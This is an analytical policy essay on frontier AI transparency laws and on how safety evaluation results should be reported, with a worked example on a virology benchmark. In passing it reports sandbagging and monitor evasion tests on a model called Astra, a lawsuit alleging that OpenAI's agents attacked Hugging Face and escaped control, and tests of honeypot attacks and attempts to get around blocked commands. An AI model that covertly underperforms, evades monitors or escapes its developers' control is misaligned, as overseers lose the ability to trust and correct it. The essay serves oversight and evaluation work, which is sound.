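OpenAI could leave a test out of Astra's launch post and Anthropic could reword its CB-2 threshold without outside approval, but laws now limit some of this freedom. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. These laws appear to require little disclosure of how the results were measured, so a developer could comply without giving readers enough information to interpret a score. The European Union's code of practice calls for much more detail about methods, but mostly in a report that only a regulator sees.

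### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report has seven items, none of which is a test result: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments,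 their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

Under the deadline, Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" would now depend on how much computing went into the model, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Developers still have some freedom over updates, because each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

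The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A virology test is clearly relevant to this definition, but most tests of medical advice or sycophancy are not.

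Even for a virology test, the duty to summarise results is weak. A report could arguably cover the assessment, the result and the outside involvement in three sentences, without giving a score: "We assessed biological risk under our framework. The model remained below our threshold. One outside group took part." The law doesn't define a summary, so a regulator might insist on more, but would have little specific wording to rely on. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice.

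A large developer must also publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it defines thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. This gives readers a general account of the developer's methods, but not the measurement basis of any particular test.

### Redactions, misleading statements and internal use

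SB 53 lets a developer make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is sensible for a virology question with the pathogen blacked out, but it applies only to information the developer removes from a document. If the developer never wrote in its summary that the model had five tries, the rule doesn't require it to explain the omission.

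The ban on misleading statements may help readers more. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it should also cover launch posts and interviews.

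An accurate number could presumably break this rule if it misleads. For example, a court could reasonably find it misleading for a developer to announce that its safeguards against bioweapons requests stop 98% of attacks, knowing that an attacker with a hundred tries nearly always gets through. Small inconsistencies, such as the two different honeypot rates that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 Sol on Astra's release, would probably not count as material.

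SB 53 also covers models that the public can't yet use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Internal use can begin well before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

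The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but no matching fine.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York copied much of California's wording. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same seven basic items, requires the same summaries from large developers, and sets the same rules on redaction and misleading statements. The Senate gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date.

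A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach. This could improve accounts of methods, but the extra detail is about the framework rather than each test. A large developer must also agree its schedule for internal-use summaries with a new state office, and file a statement every two years identifying itself, its main owners and its contacts. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

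The new office may eventually matter more than any of these differences. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that it can make rules. If that power covers the content of reports, the office could define what counts as an adequate summary without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Its transparency report provisions are similar to California's, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they too encourage best practice without requiring it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format to make their claims easier to verify. Software could then collect results from many reports automatically, but the scores won't be comparable if developers tested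 their models differently.

The largest addition in the Illinois law is an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, so a developer with a weak test could pass by running it exactly as it committed to in its framework.

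California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and monthly updates to the person who raised them, although Davis Wright Tremaine also lists these as an improvement on the law. Such channels are relevant to reporting because an employee may be the only person able to say that a published result left out a bad run.

Some of the Illinois duties start earlier than the audits. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, lists 1 January 2027 for a disclosure statement identifying the developer and 1 January 2028 for the framework. Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* reported a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation before the governor signed the bill.

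### Europe's code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also keep technical documentation that describes their evaluations in detail, including results, criteria and metrics, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

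The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. A developer that doesn't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

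A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report describes the evaluations and their results, explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no full account of such conditions in the spring 2025 reports.

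The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can't pick the most impressive ones. Five samples are a reasonable check for widespread problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 20% of the questions in a large test are badly worded, five random samples will include at least one of them about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If only 5% are badly worded, the chance is about 23%.

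The public sees much less. Developers publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. A European official could therefore read five answers from a virology test while a researcher outside government sees only a general description of the result. This compromise is reasonable for hazardous questions, but outsiders also miss harmless details, such as the number of tries, unless the developer chooses to publish them.

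Companies may be able to write one internal-use report for California, New York and the EU. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a common standard for the three jurisdictions, though it has no legal force. Under it, a developer would prepare a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that this use is safe and include a set of key indicators. The developer would share indicators about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

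### The five side by side

The main federal measure is a White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) describes commitments to use internal controls and outside auditors, which can't be enforced in court. The reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves and don't list any results they must publish.

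| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or confidential | Public report, confidential internal-use summaries | Public report, confidential internal-use summaries | Public report | Full report to regulator, public summary where necessary | No public report in the reported terms |
| Results | Summary | Summary | Machine-readable summary | Yes | None reported |
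| Methods | General approach | General approach, "in detail" | General approach | Yes, for each evaluation | None reported |
| Named metrics | None | None | None reported | None | None reported |
| Outside check | Developer reports the extent of any | Developer reports the extent of any | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | External evaluators, with exceptions | Outside auditors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation, as reported | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

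The row on metrics is the most important for comparing companies. As far as the available texts and summaries show, developers can choose their own tests under all of these laws and codes, and can replace a critical indicator with a more flattering measure as long as they don't mislead anyone about the risk.

### Enforcement so far

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how California should implement SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The study discloses that, since completing their work on it, one writer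 has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

How much verification SB 53 provides is disputed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's wording mostly supports this objection. The state receives documents and can sue, but no official is required to rerun a test or inspect the unredacted results. The Carnegie study also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

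California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They regulate who may carry out audits but don't require developers to undergo one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson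 said that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the case could still involve violations of SB 53. Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. He may have preferred the older laws because a court can order both under them, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

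Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Should the law prescribe what a report contains?

California deliberately chose flexibility. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes requirements whose details companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The Carnegie study adds that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies.

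The tests that OpenAI retired around Astra's release support this argument. If a law written in 2025 had named the protein-binding test, OpenAI might still have to report a score that depended on a revealing variable name.

The first argument for prescribing what reports must contain is the laws' own stated purpose. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, and New York's bill has nearly the same sentence. The laws make reporting mandatory but do very little to standardise it. Two companies can both comply while one reports the average of many attempts and the other reports the best of five.

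A law can let developers choose their own tests but require them to disclose a few facts about each one, such as how many questions it had and how many tries the model was given. Readers will need these facts whichever benchmarks are in use. The argument that tests age quickly is therefore much weaker against this kind of law than against one that names particular tests, where it is strong.

Requiring developers to disclose even these facts has drawbacks. A trial with human participants needs a different description from a set of multiple-choice questions, and a badly chosen list could encourage developers to supply only the listed items and omit everything else. They might also publish fewer tests if each one created more legal duties. The list should be short, and an agency that can revise its rules is probably better suited to maintaining it than a legislature.

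California may soon set more specific requirements. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and a requirement that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. SB 53 names no such metric, but companies could still count this one differently unless the state also defined what qualifies as automation. All of these proposals need new legislation, which legislators can introduce from 7 December.

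## What should a report state about each measurement?

A developer can publish a test's measurement basis before a law requires it. The ten fields below combine items from several published proposals, and most take a sentence to fill in. STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three reports, covers much of the same information for chemical and biological benchmarks. The ten fields should also work for tests of hacking or of a model's own unsafe behaviour.

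| Field | What the developer states | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion the result is meant to support | Treating exam answers as proof of what the model can do in a laboratory |
| Test and version | Name, version, number and format of questions, scoring rule | Comparing scores from two different tests that share a name |
| Model version and safeguards | The exact snapshot, and which filters and refusal training were active | Mistaking refusal for inability, or an early snapshot for the released model |
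| Elicitation and budget | Harness, tools, prompts, reasoning effort, time or computing limits | Mistaking a half-hearted test for a weak model |
| Attempts | Tries per question, and whether the score is an average or the best try | Taking a best-of-five score for typical performance |
| Grader and error rate | Who or what marked the answers, and how often it errs in each direction | Blaming or crediting the model for the grader's mistakes |
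| Uncertainty | A confidence interval and what it covers | Reading chance variation as progress |
| Comparison group | Who the people were, how many took part and under what conditions | Assuming that "expert" means the same thing in every report |
| Prior threshold | The score that would have changed the decision, and when the developer set it | Believing that the score decided the verdict when the developer drew the line afterwards |
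| Known weaknesses | Leaked or faulty questions, signs of evaluation awareness, shortcuts | Giving a flawed result full weight |

A report should state what a high or low score would show. In one of the biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model has to predict how mutations change a human protein. OpenAI says that this task is not itself a threat and is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability. A high score would be much less informative, because a model could do well on the constrained task and still fail at open-ended design. Without that explanation, a reader might take a high score as proof of danger.

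A report should state the scoring rule along with the test's name, because the rule can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical advice for clinicians, GPT-6 Sol scores 59.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 64.1. The older model's answers are about twice as long, and longer answers tend to earn more points. After OpenAI adjusts for length, the newer model leads 60.8 to 60.5. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and the size of the length penalty, so readers can judge whether the newer model's answers are worse or just shorter.

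### Why the grader needs an error rate

Developers rarely think of the grader as a source of error on the same scale as the model, but for rare behaviours it can be a much larger one. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of cases. The grader catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The reported rate is then

r × s + (1 − r) × f

If the model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless cases, the reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If the developer then eliminated the misbehaviour, the reported rate would fall only to 1.0%, and the improvement would look trivial.

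A reader who knows a measurement's false positive rate, f, and its detection rate, s, can calculate the true rate of misbehaviour as r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f). The accuracy of the result depends on how well f is known. If the developer knows only that f is between 0.7% and 1.3%, a reported rate of 1.1% is compatible with no misbehaviour.

In one simulation, OpenAI's grader flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour in about 54,000 coding tasks. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,600 would produce about 34 flags even if Astra never misbehaved. OpenAI describes several flagged cases that look real, so some of the flags were probably correct. But its written account of the simulation gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't estimate how many were mistakes.

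People can check a grader by reading a sample of its decisions, but what they learn depends on which ones they read. In tests of dots, a product of always-on agents that run on Astra, the grader flagged one apparent attack on the honeypot. OpenAI staff reviewed it and decided it was a false alarm, which restored the score to zero. If reviewers read only flagged cases, their corrections can only lower the reported rate. They would also have to read some unflagged cases to find out what the grader missed.

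### Four published proposals

Other groups have proposed similar statements, two of them under confusingly similar names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that collects results other people have already published. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a short form for developers to fill in.

The *Evaluation Cards* tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its most useful idea is to replace the usual label, a model and a test name, with one that also specifies the part of the benchmark, the metric and who reported the score. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is listed as accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The tool also warns readers when settings are missing and when organisations report very different scores for the same measurement.

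Reuel and colleagues used the tool to audit public reporting. In 96.5% of cases, at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers almost none. Only about 2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in developers' own documents but not in the databases the tool uses, so the figures better reflect what a reader can easily find than what developers have ever disclosed.

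Reuel and colleagues leave out commitments that a developer makes before a test, such as its planned protocol, and suggest recording them in separate registration systems. They wanted to include only items likely to appear in published documents, because people have seldom adopted forms that ask for more. That is reasonable for a tool that fills itself in, but it leaves out the best protection against a developer deciding what counts as a good result after seeing it.

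The *EvalCards* form lists the languages and types of input a developer tested, each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, and any outside risk assessments. It also includes a procedure for challenging a claim, which the other proposals mostly lack. The developer would link to a submission form, name the team responsible for replying, and publish its criteria and deadlines. A confirmed error would lead to a correction or another test.

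Its completed examples also show how a form can fail. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists a safety score of 80.6 but gives the metric as "N.A", so readers can't tell what the score measures. In the card for a small Qwen model, the entire safety section reads "N.A". That might mean that nobody ran a safety test, that somebody ran one but didn't publish it, or that the authors didn't think one applied. Readers should react very differently to each of these, so a better form would make the developer choose between "not done", "withheld" and "doesn't apply", and give a reason.

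Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards template focuses on the people and circumstances behind a test. A report that follows it should state the testers' expertise, their access to the model, how the developer chose and paid them, and when the results will go out of date. It should also give the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind each choice. Staufer and colleagues refer readers to other guides for the technical details of particular kinds of test. They don't recommend who should see sensitive details, though they note that redaction is a familiar solution.

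*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, fills that last gap. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer, who may need every detail to fix a problem. It is also the most specific of the four about graders. Evaluators who use a language model as a grader should give the model's version and prompt, and say how far people checked its decisions.

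| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Cards* | Automatic collection, an exact path to every score, warnings about missing settings | Commitments made before the test, which go in linked systems |
| *EvalCards* | A short form, and a procedure for challenging claims | Uncertainty, grader error and thresholds, in its completed examples |
| Audit Cards | Testers' expertise, access and pay, and an expiry date | Details specific to one kind of test |
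| ISED's advice | Who should see which details, and how to describe a grader | Prior thresholds, and what to do when a method changes |

Developers could treat any of these as a box-ticking exercise. ISED warns that a rigid template could encourage gaming, and wants templates to remain flexible. But some fields are much harder to fill with empty words than others. "People reviewed the grader's decisions" gives a reader almost no information. "Two biologists reread 200 of the 1,600 answers and disagreed with the grader on nine" also fits in one sentence, and a developer that never did the review would have to make up the numbers.

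### A completed statement

The table below fills in the ten fields for the virology test behind Astra's High rating, using the text and tables in OpenAI's card but not its charts. Astra scored 55.8% on the test, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct.

| Field | What the card says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra's skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, as one of four tests of whether it could help novices create known threats | Given |
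| Test and version | 322 questions from SecureBio, some with images, each with four to ten statements. Credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one. No version number | Partly given |
| Model version and safeguards | "Astra", which refused some questions. No snapshot, and nothing on whether the production filters were active | Partly given |
| Elicitation and budget | A general remark that OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds "where relevant". Nothing specific to this test | Blank |
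| Attempts | Nothing for Astra. A later table gives one attempt per question for GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Blank |
| Grader and error rate | The scoring rule, and the use of probes to detect refusals. No error rate for the probes | Partly given |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Blank |
| Comparison group | 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. Nothing on how many questions each answered or what they could look up | Partly given |
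| Prior threshold | 31%, an estimate of how well the 80th-percentile expert would do. No date | Partly given |
| Known weaknesses | A general warning that test results are a lower bound on ability. Nothing on whether these questions have leaked | Partly given |

The missing details don't make the High rating doubtful. With 322 questions, the margin of error is at most about 5.4 points either way, so Astra is clearly above 31%. The details matter more for comparing Astra with another model, or OpenAI's result with someone else's.

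Readers can partly reconstruct one of the blanks, the number of runs. A single run through 322 questions can't produce a score of 55.78%, because 179 right answers would be 55.59% and 180 would be 55.90%. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs. Five is the smallest number of runs that fits both published scores, with 898 right answers out of 1,610, or 1,016 if refusals count as right, though larger numbers would fit too. Readers shouldn't have to work this out, since the developer could write "average of five runs".

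Definitions matter when comparing OpenAI's result with SecureBio's. OpenAI reports in the same card that SecureBio measured 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra after correcting for refusals, compared with OpenAI's own "refusal-adjusted" 63.1%. SecureBio drops refused questions from the total, while OpenAI counts them as correct. If refusals account for the whole difference between OpenAI's two scores, its result by SecureBio's method would be about 60.2%. A different snapshot, different prompts or chance could easily explain the remaining gap of 2.4 points.

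The known-weaknesses field would also bring together warnings that are now in separate parts of the card. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that telling Astra to do badly on a different multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so the results aren't evidence that it held back on the virology test. But someone who reads only the virology entry wouldn't learn that this is possible.

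Safety teams have little time before a launch to complete these fields, but much of the statement stays the same from one release to the next. For the virology test, OpenAI could reuse the claim, the description of the questions, the expert scores and the threshold. Its appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna takes this approach to some extent, referring readers to the main card for descriptions and adding only what is new. The software that runs the test should already record the snapshot, settings and number of runs. A developer could also reserve the full statement for headline metrics and for tests that inform a safety decision, which would fit ISED's view that disclosure should be proportionate to the risk.

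### What to withhold, and what to publish instead

Leaked questions and hazardous details need different solutions.

To limit leaks, the developer can publish a small part of the test and hide the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, recommends doing this with prompts in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, so that experts can judge the test without models memorising it. SecureBio wrote the virology questions, so OpenAI might need SecureBio's permission to publish any.

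If a test's owner publishes many of the questions and hides the rest, ISED suggests comparing a model's results on the two parts to check for contamination. Suppose the owner splits 200 questions at random and publishes half, and a later model answers 80% of the published half and 60% of the hidden half correctly. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so a gap of 20 points is good evidence that the model had been exposed to the published questions or close copies. ISED adds that hiding only a few questions does little to prevent contamination, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The owner would have to hide a large share.

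Hazardous details need an attestation, because readers can't judge what they aren't allowed to see. A useful attestation names the outside body, says who paid it, and identifies the version of the model and the date. It also states what the body saw, what it did and what it concluded, including any disagreement with the developer. Compare two invented statements about the virology test:

- "An independent organisation reviewed our methodology and found it appropriate."
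- "We read all 322 questions and their answers, and reran 60 of them on the released model. We consider four answers wrong. Correcting them would change the score by less than two points."

The first is nearly worthless, and a developer could quickly get it from a friendly reviewer. The second would let a reader trust the score without seeing the questions. It would also commit the outside body to specific claims that could damage its reputation if they were false.

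OpenAI based part of its biological safeguards on three attack scenarios that it keeps secret. The Astra card says that OpenAI shared them with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation, but doesn't name these parties or report what they thought. The card's account of SecureBio's testing is much better. It names the organisation, explains that the production filters were off, and includes a result that looks bad for safety, the first response to get full marks for evading the screening of DNA orders. But this account is a summary in OpenAI's own card, and a signed statement from SecureBio would carry more weight.

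### When the method changes

When a developer changes a test, it should recompute the old results with the new method, so that readers don't mistake the change in method for a change in the models. Companies usually do this when they change an accounting method. They restate earlier years' figures so that investors don't mistake the change for growth. If the developer can't recompute the old results, it should clearly mark the break so that nobody draws a trend line through it.

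In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon estimates, cutting the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Because the size of the cut varied, readers couldn't fix an old table by taking 20% off every number. Suppose the correction lowers an older model's estimate from 5 hours to 4 and a newer model's from 10 to 8. The newer model's horizon is still twice as long, but someone who compares its corrected 8 hours with the older model's uncorrected 5 will conclude that it is only 1.6 times as long. Anyone who had copied METR's earlier figures into a forecast would need to replace all of them.

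OpenAI handled a similar change fairly well on 22 September. It had slightly updated five of its alignment tests: blocked commands, warnings, the honeypot, dishonesty in coding tasks and a broken search tool. It ran the new versions on Astra as well as on the newly released models, so readers can compare all the models on the same version. It also kept the original results in the main card and added a dated note there.

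OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed, though. The rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%, and readers can't tell whether the new scenarios prompt more attempts, the grader is stricter, or the difference is partly chance. One sentence about each test would have settled this. OpenAI also says that a new scoring method and new infrastructure slightly increase ExploitBench scores, but not by how much. When it corrected Astra's HealthBench results on the same day, it replaced the old numbers in the table, so someone who had quoted the original score would have to find an earlier copy to see how large the error was.

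A good restatement would give the old figure, the new figure, the date and the reason, and say which older models the developer tested again. The work required depends on what changed. If only the grader is new, the developer can regrade saved answers without running the old model. New questions or a new harness require running the old model again, which may be impossible if the developer has retired it. In that case, the developer can still run both versions of the test on one current model. This gives readers a rough idea of how much the change affects scores, but not a conversion factor, because the change might affect another model's scores differently.

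### Registering a test before running it

Restatement deals with changes that a developer announces, and registration in advance helps readers notice unannounced ones. In medicine, the sponsor of a clinical trial normally enters it in a public registry before enrolling patients. The entry lists the main outcome, such as deaths within a year, and the planned number of patients. If the published paper emphasises a different outcome, readers can see the switch. They can also look for registered trials that never led to a paper. Sponsors still switch outcomes and leave trials unpublished, but registration makes both much easier to catch.

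An AI developer could register most of the ten fields before it tests a new model, because it already knows the claim, the test, the number of attempts, the grader, the comparison group and the threshold. After testing, it would add the result and list any departures from the plan. It should be free to depart from the plan if it explains why, so that it doesn't have to rely on a faulty test like the protein-binding one that OpenAI retired.

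Developers also test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and registering each of those runs would be pointless. The entry needs to cover only the run that informs the release decision, as long as the developer says in advance how it will choose that run. Otherwise, the developer could test ten versions and report the one with the most reassuring score.

A developer can also publicly register a secret test. It writes the full plan and publishes only the plan's hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the plan would change the hash, so a regulator or auditor who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the file since the registration date. Publishing the hash takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the questions.

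Alongside the individual entries, the developer would publish a full list of its tests, with a reason for each missing result. The Astra card already contains much of this information, but readers have to gather it from different sections. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It didn't run the biology tests for the Critical level on GPT-6 Luna because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High. It also states a rule for leaving unreliable results out of its study of whether monitors can detect misbehaviour, for example when a test produced fewer than three instances of the behaviour. These reasons are sensible, but OpenAI cites only precedent for leaving Luna out of the tests of how well a model can control its own written reasoning, saying that this is "in line with previous system cards".

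Registration is weaker for AI than for medicine in one respect. An AI developer can run a test overnight, look at the score, and register the test the next morning as if it had never seen the result. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial first, because it needs hospitals, doctors and hundreds of patients. To rule out a secret AI test, someone outside the company would need access to its computing logs.

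## Which few indicators should every safety report carry?

A complete description of each test helps readers interpret a developer's results, but two developers could fill in all ten fields for every result and still have no test in common. A short standing list of critical indicators would put the same few measures in every report, alongside the longer account.

Readers could then compare developers with each other, and each developer with its own past. The list could also give early warning. Suppose a worrying rate doubles every quarter, from 5 to 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 40. Someone who sees the rate every quarter can start preparing at 20, but someone who sees it once a year sees 5 and then 80, which is already past the threshold.

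### The accounting analogy

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued that nobody could regulate companies if each reported its finances in its own way. He wanted AI companies to agree on a set of operating metrics and report them regularly, starting with the ones they already used to run their systems. An independent body would turn the best of these into standards, regulators would require companies to follow them, and auditors would check the figures.

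His model was American accounting. Businesses had developed their own bookkeeping methods over centuries, and after the 1929 crash a private institute of accountants set out to standardise the best of them. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to report their finances in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which now writes the rules, did not take over until 1973.

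Accountants could measure both revenue and debt in dollars, but AI developers have no common unit for a virology score and a jailbreak's success rate. The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs, also found agreement difficult. In a foreword to *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), a repost of one of his essays, the project admitted that it "didn't get very far initially" because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology.

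The project still supports standards, but it now focuses on the logs that companies already keep to monitor their own systems, and on building disclosure into the protocols that AI products use to communicate. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a later working paper by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposed that US companies report AI incidents and other important facts to investors under securities law.

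The project's experience is a good reason to doubt that the industry will soon agree on a full set of AI accounts. It is weaker evidence against a list of five measures, especially if some of them come from logs that developers already have.

### OpenAI's standing list

OpenAI tried something similar in May 2025, when it launched its Safety Evaluations Hub. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes four sections: harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (factual errors) and instruction hierarchy (whether a model follows the right source when instructions conflict). OpenAI gave scores for several of its models in each section. It said that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let it keep sharing results over time.

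The hub made it easier to compare OpenAI's models with each other, but not with competitors' models, because OpenAI used its own tests. None of the four sections covered dangerous abilities such as hacking, or what agents did inside the company. OpenAI promised only to update the page "periodically", so readers didn't know when to expect new results. The Tom's Guide article dates from the launch, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI still maintains the hub. A standing list needs a fixed schedule so readers can tell when an update is late.

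### What makes an indicator critical?

A critical indicator should bear on a decision. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, applies this principle to corporate reporting in general. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) treats information as material if it helps someone make a decision, and warns that unnecessary detail can obscure what matters. If a number's value would not change what a developer, regulator or customer does, the number can stay in the long report.

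Two competent teams with the same data should also compute the same value. This is hard even for quantities that sound easy to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that regulators can't rely on thresholds for development cost or computing power until they settle what counts towards each.

An indicator's value has to stay comparable from one model to the next. No single benchmark can provide that indefinitely, because tests meant to last for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

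An indicator should be hard to improve without improving safety, and the developer must be able to publish it safely. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers share training details only with governments, but share evidence about risks and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. They acknowledged that the two kinds of information overlap. A single rate usually reveals much less than the evidence behind it, so indicators are safer to publish.

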